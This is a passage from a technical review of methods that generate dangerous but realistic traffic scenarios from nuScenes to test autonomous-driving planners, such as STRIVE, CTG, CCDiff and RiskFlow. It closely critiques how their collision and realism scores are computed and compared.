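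In a repeat of the experiment using drone recordings of a dense junction in Frankfurt, 14.0% of rollouts at a half-second interval collided after open-loop training and 5.8% after closed-loop training. The difference was 8.2 percentage points, compared with under 1 point on nuScenes. A researcher with only the nuScenes figures could easily conclude that the training method hardly matters.

They argue for training with a mixture of reactive and replayed vehicles. The mixture gave the lowest collision rates at intervals from 1 to 3 seconds, but its advantage was often smaller than the variation between training runs. The difference between training with only reactive vehicles and only replayed ones was clearer in the first second of a rollout, when the model trained with reactive vehicles had over 23% fewer collisions. In the last two seconds, the model trained with replayed vehicles did better,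 possibly because the simulated neighbours had drifted or become passive by then.

*RiskFlow* also reports figures for undirected traffic, which Li, Lan and colleagues generated without guiding vehicles towards collisions or making them stay on the road. At least one pair of vehicles collided in 44% of scenes when the model controlled two vehicles and in 47% when it controlled ten. The vehicles' average distance from their recorded positions rose from 1.3 metres with two to 2.7 metres with ten, and the off-road rate rose from 1.5% to 2.3%.

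The collision rate stayed nearly constant with five times as many controlled vehicles, which suggests that much of it comes from something other than the model's driving, such as recorded boxes that already overlap. The rise in off-road driving is easier to attribute to the model, although 2.3% of positions is still fairly low given that nothing corrected cars that left the road.

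## How are dangerous scenarios generated from nuScenes scenes?

A traffic model trained on nuScenes gives crashes very little probability, so testers who want one have to provoke it. The hard part is making the traffic both dangerous and realistic. Any program can force a collision by steering a simulated car at the ego vehicle, but engineers learn little if that car jumps the kerb and accelerates across a lawn.

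Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, treat this as a matter of reweighting the model's own probabilities. If p(τ) is the probability that the trained model gives to a set of paths τ, and J(τ) is a score for how well those paths meet the tester's aim, the generator should sample from

p\*(τ) ∝ p(τ) × exp(J(τ))

Suppose a car at a side road gives way with probability 0.99, pulls out in front of the ego vehicle with probability 0.01, and drives over the traffic island to hit the ego vehicle with probability one in a million. If the danger score J is 0, 4 and 6 for these three choices, the weights become 0.99, 0.55 and 0.0004. The car now pulls out in about 36% of samples, but it still very rarely drives over the island, even though that choice has the highest danger score.

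Nobody can list every possible path and reweight it, so each method needs a way to search or sample.

### STRIVE: searching for a crash

STRIVE, the earliest of these methods, was introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021). It first trains a network on nuScenes to compress each vehicle's next 6 seconds of motion into a short list of numbers, called a latent code. A decoder turns the codes back into motion. Another network uses the map and the last 2 seconds of traffic to estimate which codes are likely. The decoder outputs accelerations and passes them through a model of how a car steers, so even an unlikely code gives a path that a car could physically follow.

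The search starts from the latent codes that reproduce a recorded scene. In each round, STRIVE decodes the codes into traffic, runs the planner in that traffic, measures how close the planner came to a crash, and changes the codes to bring it closer. It can't directly calculate how the planner would respond to a small change, because many planners are ordinary programs that don't allow this. STRIVE therefore uses a stand-in for the planner, with its own latent code, and keeps adjusting that code to make the decoded path match the planner's actual path. By the end of the search, the stand-in's path was on average 1.23 metres from that of the rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues tested.

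No one has to choose the attacker in advance. STRIVE minimises

L = Σ δ × d²

where d is the distance between a vehicle and the planner's car at one moment, the sum covers all vehicles and moments, and δ is proportional to exp(−d). A vehicle that comes within 2 metres gets about 20 times the weight of one that comes within 5 metres, so the search concentrates on whichever car is already closest to a collision.

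Other terms penalise unlikely codes, changes from the recorded scene, and crashes between the other cars. The likely attacker is largely exempt from the first two, so the learned model restrains it least, even though its behaviour matters most. Rempe and colleagues found that without this exemption it could hardly ever hit the planner, because the training data contain no collisions.

STRIVE then checks whether the planner could have avoided the crash. It holds the other vehicles close to their new paths and searches for a different path for the planner's car. If it finds none, it discards the scene. This removes cases in which several cars box the planner in, but the test is lenient because the search uses the other cars' whole future paths, which a driver would have to guess.

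Rempe and colleagues took 1,200 eight-second clips from nuScenes and kept the fewer than 500 that looked most likely to yield a useful crash. Their rule-based planner replanned five times a second and couldn't change lanes. It collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of the new crashes. About 24% of the altered scenes therefore produced an avoidable crash. When the planner replayed the human driver's path instead, the collision rate was higher, at 43.7%, presumably because a car on a fixed path can't dodge.

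They also built a simpler attacker, a single preselected car with no learned traffic model. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, the simpler attacker accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²), and a smaller share of its crashes had a solution (73.4% against 83.5%). The learned model evidently helps, even when it constrains the attacker only loosely.

STRIVE takes 6 to 7 minutes to process a scene with ten vehicles, and its output is a fixed set of paths. If engineers test a second planner in the same scene, the other cars repeat movements chosen to make the first one crash and do not react to the second, which is also the main weakness of log replay. Pal and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the user has little control over the kind of danger STRIVE finds.

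### Making traffic out of noise

Most later methods use a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. Zhong and colleagues' version, CTG, generates a list of accelerations and turning rates for each car, and the unicycle model converts this list into a path.

To train it, they take the recorded actions and mix in random noise:

noisy actions = √ᾱ × recorded actions + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

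The number ᾱ sets how much of the recorded actions remains after noise is added. At ᾱ = 0.64 the mixture is 0.8 times the recorded actions plus 0.6 times the noise, and near ᾱ = 0 it is almost all noise. The network learns to recover the recorded actions from the noisy actions, the noise level, the map and the recent motion of nearby vehicles.

To generate new traffic, CTG starts with pure noise. The network estimates the clean actions, and the program uses this estimate to make a slightly less noisy version, which goes back into the network. After 100 such steps, the noise has become a plan. Different starting noise gives different plans.

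In a version where the paths didn't have to obey the unicycle model, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road rose from 16% to 61%.

### Guidance

Guidance steers this process without retraining the network. At each step, the trained model gives an average μ and a variance Σ for the next, less noisy list of actions. Guidance moves the average:

μ′ = μ + Σ × ∇J(μ)

Here ∇J is the gradient of the tester's score, meaning the direction in which small changes to the actions raise J fastest.

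For example, a car may be about to brake at 2 m/s² to let the ego vehicle pass. If J rises by 5 for every 1 m/s² less braking, and Σ is 0.04, guidance changes the planned acceleration by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, from −2.0 to −1.8 m/s². Near the end of the process, when Σ might be 0.001, the same gradient changes the acceleration by only 0.005 m/s². Guidance therefore has most of its effect early, while the plan is still vague.

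The altered actions then go back into the network, which can adjust the rest of the plan to fit. If the car brakes less, the network may also widen the turn. This is the main argument for steering during generation instead of editing the finished plan. Zhong and colleagues compared the two approaches using a speed-limit rule, and editing afterwards was worse on every measure they used.

They calculate the shift with a standard optimisation method and cap its size at each step. They also generate several guided plans and keep the one with the best score.

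### What to aim for

CTG expresses its objectives in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay below this speed" or "eventually reach this point". Each rule has a score for how far a path satisfies or breaks it, and CTG uses that score as J. If the limit is 10 m/s and a car plans to drive at 8, 9 and then 12 m/s, the score for "always below 10" is 10 − 12 = −2, because the worst moment determines the score. Following the score's gradient lowers the planned speed at that moment.

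Zhong and colleagues designed CTG for ordinary traffic as well as for tests. nuScenes doesn't include speed limits, so they set one for each scene at the 75th percentile of its moving vehicles' speeds. Guidance towards this limit cut violations by almost 99%, and the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 30% to 16%. But when they guided cars to stay on the road, that share rose to 46%, so guidance can evidently improve the behaviour it targets while making other behaviour worse.

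Writing a formula for every new kind of danger takes expertise. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2023) presents CTG++, which lets the user type a request such as "vehicle A should collide with vehicle B". GPT-4, a language model, turns the request into code that computes a score, using a few worked examples and some ready-made functions for handling coordinates. The score then guides the diffusion model. This method doesn't need a large collection of driving scenes paired with descriptions, which didn't exist.

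CTG++ also generates all the vehicles in a scene together. CTG guides them together but runs its network separately for each one, so a car may brake while the one behind it keeps going. Given the same GPT-4 code, both systems met the collision request, but 36% of vehicles crashed or left the road under CTG, compared with 26% under CTG++. In one scene shown in the paper, CTG produced the collision off the road while a bystander followed an odd, curving path.

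The language step adds a source of error, because GPT-4 can write code that runs but doesn't do what the user asked, and CTG++ doesn't check for this. CTG++ also handles requests that depend heavily on the map poorly. *LD-Scene* (2025) narrows the task by supplying functions for off-road driving and collisions. Its language model writes the code for the attack, sets the attack's strength and chooses the weight of each term. The instructions allow collisions only between the attacker and the ego vehicle.

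*Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) is designed around an adversary that tries to collide with the ego vehicle. The user chooses the adversary and the type of collision. A diffusion model generates the traffic in a closed loop, so the adversary can respond when the ego vehicle changes course, which it can't do in STRIVE's finished scenes. According to Pal and colleagues, Safe-Sim uses proposed paths to steer the adversary and concentrates on junctions.

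The choice of score affects the kind of crash that results. A score based on distance alone treats a car that is passing harmlessly in the next lane as nearly a success. Pal and colleagues use one based on time to collision:

J = Σ exp(−t²/2λₜ − d²/2λ_d)

At each moment in the plan, t is the time until the two cars would be closest if both kept moving as they are, and d is the distance between them at that point. The two λ values set how quickly the score falls as t and d grow. The score is high only when the cars are about to come very close.

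Pal and colleagues found that this tends to steer the attacker toward the ego vehicle's current position, which often causes abrupt crashes that no driver could avoid. They therefore compare the attacker's position with the ego vehicle's position a little later. The attacker then cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, leaving the planner some time to respond. This change makes avoidable crashes more likely from the outset, whereas STRIVE discards bad scenes at the end.

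*CrashDiffuser* (2026) uses distance to pull the attacker toward its target, starting when the two are still 80 metres apart. At every replanning step, it also generates 20 guided paths and carries out the most dangerous one, judged by collision score, which can make the attacker very persistent. BITS, by contrast, picks the safest of 50 plans.

### Which cars to steer

Lin and colleagues point out that guidance can create a conflict within a car's plan. The trained model pulls the plan towards normal driving, while the collision score pulls it towards a crash. If the two pulls oppose each other, adding them may give a plan that is neither natural nor dangerous.

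This is another reason CCDiff controls only its highest-ranked vehicles. To rank them, it links two vehicles if their time to collision is below a threshold. It then weights each link by the network's attention, a learned measure of how strongly one vehicle's past affects the plan for another. It finds groups of closely linked vehicles, counts how often each vehicle appears in them, and guides the vehicles with the highest counts.

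In one of the paper's examples, car 13 turns left across traffic, which causes car 7 to change lanes and get in the way of car 5. Ranking cars by distance could easily miss car 13, since it isn't the nearest car to the conflict.

Lin and colleagues compared their ranking of vehicles with two others, using five controlled vehicles. Collisions occurred in 46% of scenes with their ranking, 37% with a ranking by distance, and 31% with a ranking made by a person. Their ranking also led to less off-road driving. They call the links between vehicles causal, but a short time to collision and a large attention weight only suggest that two cars affect each other. Neither establishes what one car would have done if the other had been absent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the method is hard to evaluate directly and needs careful tuning.

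### RiskFlow: one step, then thirty corrections

CCDiff and CTG both run their networks 100 times to produce one plan. RiskFlow needs only one run. During training, Li, Lan and colleagues draw a straight line from random noise to the recorded actions:

z = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded actions, with t going from 0 to 1

The network learns the average velocity between two points on this line. At run time, it predicts the average velocity over the whole line, and the program adds that velocity to the noise to get the planned action. If one noise value is −0.7 and the network's output is 1.2, the planned action is 0.5. RiskFlow does this in one step, whereas a diffusion model makes many small corrections.

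Once the network has generated the actions, RiskFlow applies guidance to those of the controlled cars. It changes them 30 times, calculates the resulting paths after each change, and uses two terms to decide on the next change. The first is the distance from each controlled car to the nearest car that isn't controlled, added up over the 5.2 seconds of the plan. The second penalises leaving the road. The actions of all other cars stay as the network generated them.

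In an invented scene, car A is driving north at 10 m/s, 30 metres from a crossing point. Car B is approaching the same point from the right at 8 m/s, 24 metres away from it. Car C is parked next to A's lane, only 5 metres from A.

RiskFlow chooses which vehicles the tester controls by ranking them by time to collision before the simulation starts, and it keeps that choice throughout. Suppose cars A and B will both reach a crossing point in 3 seconds if they keep their speeds. RiskFlow caps times at 20 seconds and converts them to a risk between 0 and 1, so this pair gets (20 − 3) / 20 = 0.85. A is much closer to a parked car than to B, but that pair gets 0 because A will not hit the parked car on its present course. If the tester controls only one car, RiskFlow chooses B.

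In the network's plan, B brakes at 2 m/s² to let A go first. When A reaches the crossing point, B is still 9 metres short of it. For every 0.1 m/s² less that B brakes, it would be 45 centimetres closer at that moment, so braking less improves the first term. If B didn't brake at all, the cars would collide.

B could also get closer to A by cutting the corner across the pavement. To prevent this, RiskFlow places a grid of 100 points over the car's outline and penalizes any that fall outside the drivable area. The penalty's gradient steers B back. Positions later in the plan count for less, with weights falling from 66% half a second ahead to under 1% at the last position. This does limited harm because B follows only the first half-second before it gets a new plan. The vehicle model also stops B from jumping sideways, because B's path can change only through acceleration and turning.

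The push is probably gentle. RiskFlow uses the Adam optimisation method with a learning rate of 0.001, which typically changes each number by about 0.001 per correction, or 0.03 after 30 corrections, in rescaled units. If one unit stood for 2 m/s², B's braking could fall by about 0.06 m/s², which would bring it only 27 centimetres closer after 3 seconds. Guidance of this strength could turn a very near miss into a collision, but it wouldn't make B drive on if it was clearly going to give way. The first term also treats moving and parked cars alike, so a controlled car near a parked one may simply drift towards it.

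*RiskFlow* illustrates one real scene, number 0556, with five controlled cars. RiskFlow produces a collision on the road, while CCDiff produces none and sends a guided car off the road. RiskFlow's developers chose this single example, but it fits their argument that small errors build up when a method guides all 100 steps. That argument conflicts with the earlier finding that CTG works better when guided during generation. The two experiments had different aims and used different networks, so neither shows which approach is better in general.

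### How long generation takes

Li, Lan and colleagues timed four methods on 100 nuScenes scenes. Each method controlled five vehicles, replanned every half-second and ran on the same type of graphics card.

| Method | Network runs per plan | Time for 100 scenes | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG++ | 100 | 30.27 hours | 18.2 minutes |
| CCDiff | 100 | 6.25 hours | 3.8 minutes |
| CTG | 100 | 2.77 hours | 1.7 minutes |
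| RiskFlow | 1 | 1.35 hours | 49 seconds |

RiskFlow is about 22 times as fast as CTG++ but only twice as fast as CTG. Running the network once instead of CTG's 100 times halved the total time, so the guidance and the rest of the simulation must account for much of the remaining time.

The runtime given for CTG++ may not be typical. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that it took about one minute per scene to simulate 10 seconds of traffic. The two papers used different settings, and the amount of guidance may explain part of the difference. A tester would have to time CTG++ with the intended settings to know whether it was too slow.

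Speed matters most when engineers need many scenes, for example to train a driving system. At the rates in the table, generating 10,000 scenes on one card would take RiskFlow less than 6 days and CTG++ about 126 days.

### Evaluation as Evolution

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use a generator to find a driving system's failures, use those failures to improve the system, and then search for new ones. Like the other methods, theirs changes only how the trained diffusion model generates traffic. It adds a penalty for departing from the model's normal behaviour.

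It chooses attackers much as CCDiff does. It first simulates ordinary traffic, calculates time to collision for every pair of vehicles, and picks out cars that often belong to high-risk groups. A small language model then reads a description of the scene and rejects unsuitable candidates, such as parked cars and cars whose routes don't conflict with the ego vehicle's. The collision rate was 29% with randomly chosen attackers, 31% with attackers chosen by risk alone, and 54% with both steps.

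The remaining cars can form a chain in which a distant car interferes with a second car, which then gets in the ego vehicle's way, much as one car's sudden lane change makes another swerve. This spreads the attack over several drivers, none of whom has to do anything very strange.

Such a chain is unlikely to emerge from random noise, so the program sketches rough paths for it. Partway through the removal of noise, it blends these paths into the unfinished traffic:

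new state = (1 − α) × generated state + α × sketched state

The sketch has the same amount of noise as the generated traffic at that point, so the model can continue from the mixture and smooth out the details. Guidance then pushes the chosen cars towards the crash and keeps every vehicle within physical limits and traffic rules. Adding the sketch raised the collision rate from 51% to 57%.

The abstract reports improvements of 9.01% on nuScenes and up to 21.43% on nuPlan. Both are percentage-point differences in the collision failure rate, which is how often the generated traffic makes the tested driver crash. On nuScenes, the generator's rate was 60.29%, compared with 51.28% for STRIVE, the strongest of the five rivals. On nuPlan, it was 78.57%, compared with 57.14% for the only rival tested there, a version of Safe-Sim that Guo and colleagues had extended to several attackers. They used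 the generator on nuPlan without retraining it, so its attacks are not limited to the nuScenes streets it started from.

The nuPlan result may come from a small test. Both rates are multiples of 1/14 (11/14 and 8/14), and the paper averages over seven random seeds. With 28 runs, for example, the counts would be 22 and 16 crashes. The advantage is large, but a few scenes could change it considerably.

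At the same attack strength, BITS had a collision failure rate of 26%, compared with 51% for both a lane-following rule-based driver and the Intelligent Driver Model. But when BITS crashed, the closing speed averaged 19.7 m/s (71 km/h), compared with about 2 m/s for the other two. The scenes came from recordings with an average speed of 16 km/h, so some of these attackers may have been driving much faster than real traffic there.

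### Improving a driver with its own failures

In 2021, Rempe and colleagues used dangerous scenes generated by STRIVE to tune a rule-based planner. When tuned on ordinary scenes, the planner had crashed in 68.6% of a held-out set of generated scenes. They then retuned settings such as its maximum speed and how it estimates collision risk, using both kinds of scene. The crash rate fell to 51.4% in the generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones.

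They next gave the planner two groups of settings and trained a small network to switch between them based on the last 2 seconds of traffic. The planner then crashed in 54.3% of the dangerous scenes and still in only 4.6% of the ordinary ones. Changing the settings couldn't prevent most head-on crashes or crashes from behind, because the planner couldn't leave its lane. The generated scenes were useful here mainly for exposing this limitation.

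Guo and colleagues improved a similar lane-following driver. On the scenes they used for tuning, its failures fell by 100% under mild attacks and 43% under stronger ones. On nuScenes scenes not used for tuning, failures still fell by between 30.0% and 37.5%. These are relative reductions, unlike the earlier gains. A fall of 30% could mean 10 failures becoming 7, and one of 37.5% could mean 8 becoming 5, so the separate test may again have been small.

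The effect on comfort is harder to interpret. The paper reports that average acceleration on the separate scenes changed by −98% and −131%, and presents this as a sign of more cautious driving. But the size of an acceleration can't fall by more than 100%, so either the average counts braking as negative and the driver went from speeding up on balance to slowing down, or the negative numbers mean that its driving became harsher. Both tests used attacking traffic, so they also don't show whether the driver got worse on ordinary roads, as STRIVE's planner did at first.

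*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the idea to systems that drive from camera images. It compares training on scenes generated to target a particular system's weaknesses with training on untargeted ones. After training on the untargeted scenes, one of the two systems, DiffusionDrive, had a collision rate of 38.8%, no better than before. Training on the targeted scenes reduced collisions for both systems, with little change in ordinary nuScenes driving.

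The untargeted scenes had another fault that could explain part of the difference. They trained the system to copy the path that the human driver took in the original log. That driver never faced the added attacker, so the system was learning to drive as if the attacker weren't there.

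## What do the collision and realism scores measure?

Papers on dangerous traffic often summarize their results with a controllability score, based on collisions, and a realism score, based on several kinds of error. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The CCDiff paper reports 0.56 for controllability and 0.88 for realism with five controlled vehicles. These scores are hard to interpret without the counts behind them, and papers often use the same name for different counts.

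### Scenes, vehicles and seconds

Lin and colleagues, who built CCDiff, start from the scenario collision rate:

SCR = (scenes in which at least one pair of agents collides) / (all scenes)

They want collisions, so they treat a high rate as good. The name goes back to *TrafficSim* (2021), where it means the average share of vehicles in a collision and a low rate is good. The two rates can differ enormously. If scene i has nᵢ vehicles and cᵢ of them collide, then over S scenes

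vehicle-level rate = (1/S) × Σ cᵢ/nᵢ

scene-level rate = (1/S) × (number of scenes with cᵢ > 0)

The share of scenes with a collision is never lower than the share of vehicles that collide, but neither can be converted into the other without knowing how many vehicles collided in each scene. In the BITS paper, for example, 5.7% of the model's vehicles collided. In the CCDiff paper, BITS was guided towards collisions, and 41% of scenes had a collision when it controlled every vehicle.

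Vehicle-level rates can also be calculated in two ways, by averaging the rates of individual scenes or by pooling all the vehicles. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that averaging by scene gives extra weight to scenes with few agents. If both vehicles collide in a scene of two and none collide in a scene of 18, the average over scenes is 50%, but only 10% of the vehicles collided. A review, *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023), gives a single formula for "collision rate" that can count vehicles, scenarios or trajectories. The scene collision rate that Rahmani and colleagues describe leaves out the ego vehicle, which is the one a safety test is about.

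The off-road rate is the share of simulated positions that lie outside the drivable area. In the BITS test, vehicles spent 0.14% of their time off the road, and 1.0% of vehicles left it for more than a second. Guo and colleagues instead count the rollouts in which any vehicle leaves the road.

### Distance from the log and unnatural motion

Final displacement error (FDE) is the average distance between where the simulated vehicles end up and where the real ones did:

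FDE = (1/N) × Σ ‖p̂ᵢ(T) − pᵢ(T)‖

Here p̂ᵢ(T) is the simulated position of vehicle i at the final moment T, pᵢ(T) is its recorded position, and N is the number of vehicles. Average displacement error (ADE) averages the distance between simulated and recorded positions over all moments as well as all vehicles. A car that drives 1 m/s faster than its recording for 10 seconds on a straight road has an FDE of 10 metres and an ADE of about 5.

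Unnatural motion needs a different kind of measure, since a car can brake sensibly at a moment when the real driver didn't brake. Xu and colleagues collect the accelerations of all the simulated vehicles in a histogram with 20 bins, do the same for the logs, and calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two. They treat jerk in the same way. For a single quantity, the distance is

W = Σ |F_sim(k) − F_log(k)| × bin width

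where F(k) is the share of values in bin k or below. Suppose 80% of logged accelerations are near 0 and 20% near 1 m/s², while in the simulation 70% are near 0, 20% near 1 and 10% near 3 m/s². The shares at or below 0, 1 and 2 m/s² then differ by 0.1 each, so W is 0.3 m/s².

The logs are an imperfect standard for this comparison because interpolated nuScenes tracks contain false bursts of braking. A simulator that produces smoother driving than the processed log may score worse as a result.

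### Turning the measures into scores

To get the controllability score, Lin and colleagues rescale the collision rate between the lowest and highest rates in their comparison:

CS = (SCR − lowest SCR) / (highest SCR − lowest SCR)

They rescale the off-road rate, FDE and a measure of smoothness called comfort distance (CFD) in the opposite direction, so that the smallest error gets 1:

r(m) = (highest m − m) / (highest m − lowest m)

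RS = [r(off-road rate) + r(FDE) + r(CFD)] / 3

These are the results in CCDiff's paper for five controlled vehicles and a replanning interval of half a second:

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Off-road rate | FDE | CFD | Controllability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNet | 0.36 | 2.67% | 5.26 m | 3.16 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| TrafficSim | 0.41 | 2.48% | 6.23 m | 10.99 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
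| STRIVE | 0.53 | 7.50% | 13.00 m | 10.67 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| BITS | 0.39 | 0.63% | 4.67 m | 9.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| CTG | 0.42 | 1.09% | 7.40 m | 2.59 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| CCDiff | 0.46 | 1.02% | 6.59 m | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The scores are scaled between the lowest and highest values in the whole appendix table, which also covers other numbers of controlled vehicles and replanning intervals of up to 5 seconds. The lowest collision rate in the table is 0.31, for SimNet with two controlled vehicles, so a score of 0 still means collisions in 31 scenes out of 100. The highest is 0.58, for TrafficSim with a 3-second interval. CCDiff's rate of 0.46 therefore becomes a score of (0.46 − 0.31) / (0.58 − 0.31) = 0.56, and CTG's rate of 0.42 becomes 0.41.

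CCDiff's realism score is calculated the same way. Off-road rates in the table range from 0.51% to 12.21%, FDE from 3.20 to 15.00 metres and CFD from 1.88 to 11.65. CCDiff's rescaled values are 0.96, 0.71 and 0.96, which average 0.88.

This average weights the off-road rate against FDE in a way that nobody chose. Their ranges are almost equal (11.7 percentage points and 11.8 metres), so one extra percentage point off the road counts about as much as one extra metre from the log. In a 10-second scene with 20 vehicles, one percentage point is 2 seconds of driving off the road in total. A tester might consider that far worse than the average car finishing a metre farther from its recorded position. The weighting depends largely on one extreme result, TrafficSim's 12.21% off-road rate when it planned only every 5 seconds.

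### A difference of four scenes

CCDiff's lead over CTG in controllability, 0.56 to 0.41, looks substantial. It comes from 46 scenes with a collision against 42, out of 100.

If the 100 scenes were a random sample, the standard error of a rate p would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.46 and n = 100, this is 0.05, so a 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56%. If the two methods had run on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them would be

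√(0.46 × 0.54/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) = 0.07

The difference would then be 4 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +18. That is a lead of 0.15 ± 0.51 in controllability scores.

Lin and colleagues started every method from the same scenes, which allows a better comparison. Scenes in which both methods produce a collision, or neither does, say nothing about which is more effective. The comparison depends only on b, the number of scenes in which CCDiff alone produces a collision, and c, the number in which CTG alone does. The standard error of the difference is then

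√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The totals fix b − c at 4 but not b or c. If b is 12 and c is 8, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the lead. The most favourable case for CCDiff is b = 4 and c = 0, where the standard error falls to 2 points. Even then, four coin tosses would all land the same way 12.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A lead of four scenes in 100 therefore can't be statistically significant by this test, however the collisions overlap.

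A paired comparison needs both methods' outcomes on every scene, but the published tables give only totals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, a tester would need about 2,400 scenes per method with separate samples, or about 980 shared scenes if the methods disagreed in a fifth of them. nuScenes has only 150 validation scenes. Running each one several times with different random noise would average out the generator's randomness, but it wouldn't add new streets or traffic.

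CCDiff has a higher collision rate than CTG at four of the six numbers of controlled vehicles tested, and a lower one with two and four vehicles. These six comparisons are not independent if they reuse the same scenes. Some larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. For example, with five vehicles, STRIVE produced collisions in 17 more scenes than SimNet, a difference of about two and a half standard errors even without pairing the results by scene.

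### How the scores depend on the competition

With two controlled vehicles, CCDiff has a collision rate of 0.40. Its own paper converts this to a controllability score of 0.33, but *RiskFlow* gives 0.27 because it leaves out SimNet and TrafficSim. Without those two methods, the ends of the scale move from 0.31 and 0.58 to 0.34 and 0.56, so the score becomes (0.40 − 0.34) / 0.22 = 0.27. Another version of *RiskFlow* gives 0.30, and its scores fit a scale that starts at 0.33, the lowest rate among its partial versions of the methods.

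CCDiff's traffic was probably the same in both papers. For one combination of generator and guidance, Li, Lan and colleagues report the same 15 collision rates, off-road rates and FDEs that Lin and colleagues published for CCDiff. The controllability scores that Li, Lan and colleagues give for STRIVE, BITS and CTG also match CCDiff's table when converted back into rates. They may have reused the published results or reproduced them exactly. If they reused them, RiskFlow can be compared with the older methods scene by scene only if it ran on the same 100 randomly selected scenes.

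Changing the scale can reverse the order of two realism scores, because each measure's range determines its weight in the average, but it can't reverse the order of two collision rates. RiskFlow also uses different measures, replacing comfort distance with KDD, another distance between distributions of motion, and adding ADE. The table compares the two papers' realism scores for 2, 5 and 10 controlled vehicles. Its RiskFlow columns come from the version with the 0.30 figure, and the current version appears to differ by about 0.01.

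| Method | CCDiff's paper: 2 | 5 | 10 | RiskFlow's paper: 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| BITS | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| CTG | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| CTG++ | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| CCDiff | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| RiskFlow | – | – | – | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

With five vehicles, CCDiff has a better realism score than CTG and BITS in its own paper, but a worse one than both in RiskFlow's. CCDiff has a lower off-road rate and a lower FDE than CTG, so if CTG's figures also carried over, it must fall behind CTG because of the measures that changed. If RiskFlow's four measures count equally, distance from the log makes up half of the realism score, compared with a third in CCDiff's paper. Each paper's own method scores well under that paper's definition, although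 the tables don't show whether this influenced the choice of measures.

Lin and colleagues also combine the two scores by measuring how far each method lies from the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both scores. The frontier depends on which methods are compared, so adding a new method can make an older one look worse even if the older one's traffic has not changed.

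Li, Liang and colleagues also normalise their scores within their own table. *CCFM* reports CCDiff's two composite scores, abbreviated CS and RS as in the CCDiff paper, as 0.10 and 1.00. These figures are on a different scale from the 0.56 and 0.88 above, so the two sets can't be combined.

### What a collision proves

These experiments count any overlap between two bounding boxes as a collision. Xu and colleagues found that 11.4% of vehicles in the recorded nuScenes tracks collided by this measure, twice the share for BITS, mostly because the boxes were imprecise. Side collisions were the most common, at 9.3% of vehicles, as expected when cars stand close together and a box is slightly too wide or out of place.

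This is a rate per vehicle, so it can't be subtracted from CCDiff's 46%, which is a rate per scene. But the rate per scene can't be lower than the rate per vehicle, so at least 11 in 100 recorded scenes must contain an overlap. The true number is probably much higher, because 11 would be enough only if every vehicle in those scenes overlapped with another. If a quarter of the vehicles overlapped in each affected scene, about 46 in 100 recorded scenes would contain a "collision". CCDiff's test uses 10 seconds of traffic instead of 20 and may define contact differently, so the rate in its recorded scenes could be well below that.

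Running log replay through the same collision counter would easily settle the question. CCDiff's results table doesn't include log replay, and neither does RiskFlow's ablation, in which Li, Lan and colleagues switch parts of their method on and off.

Another remedy is to ignore small overlaps. TrafficSim counts a collision only if the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a small threshold. For two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, side by side with a 10-centimetre overlap, the ratio is 0.45 / 15.75, or 2.9%. A threshold of 5% would remove this false collision, but it would also remove a genuine rear-end bump in which the boxes overlapped by 20 centimetres.

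The ablation raises a more serious doubt about how well the collision rate measures control. Li, Lan and colleagues tested a diffusion generator and RiskFlow's one-step generator, each with and without two kinds of guidance: a collision objective that pulls controlled cars towards uncontrolled ones, and a map penalty that keeps the controlled cars on the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision.

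| Generator and guidance | 2 vehicles | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Off-road rate with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 46 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 4.25% |
| Diffusion, collision objective | 33 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 35 | 4.12% |
| Diffusion, map penalty | 40 | 44 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 2.01% |
| Diffusion, both | 40 | 44 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 1.02% |
| One-step, no guidance | 44 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 47 | 2.03% |
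| One-step, collision objective | 40 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 2.06% |
| One-step, map penalty | 38 | 39 | 42 | 44 | 40 | 0.89% |
| One-step, both (RiskFlow) | 39 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 0.89% |

Without an objective meant to cause collisions, the diffusion model had them in 46% to 49% of scenes. Adding only that objective reduced this to between 33% and 36%. The complete RiskFlow method also had fewer collisions than its own generator without guidance, regardless of the number of controlled vehicles.

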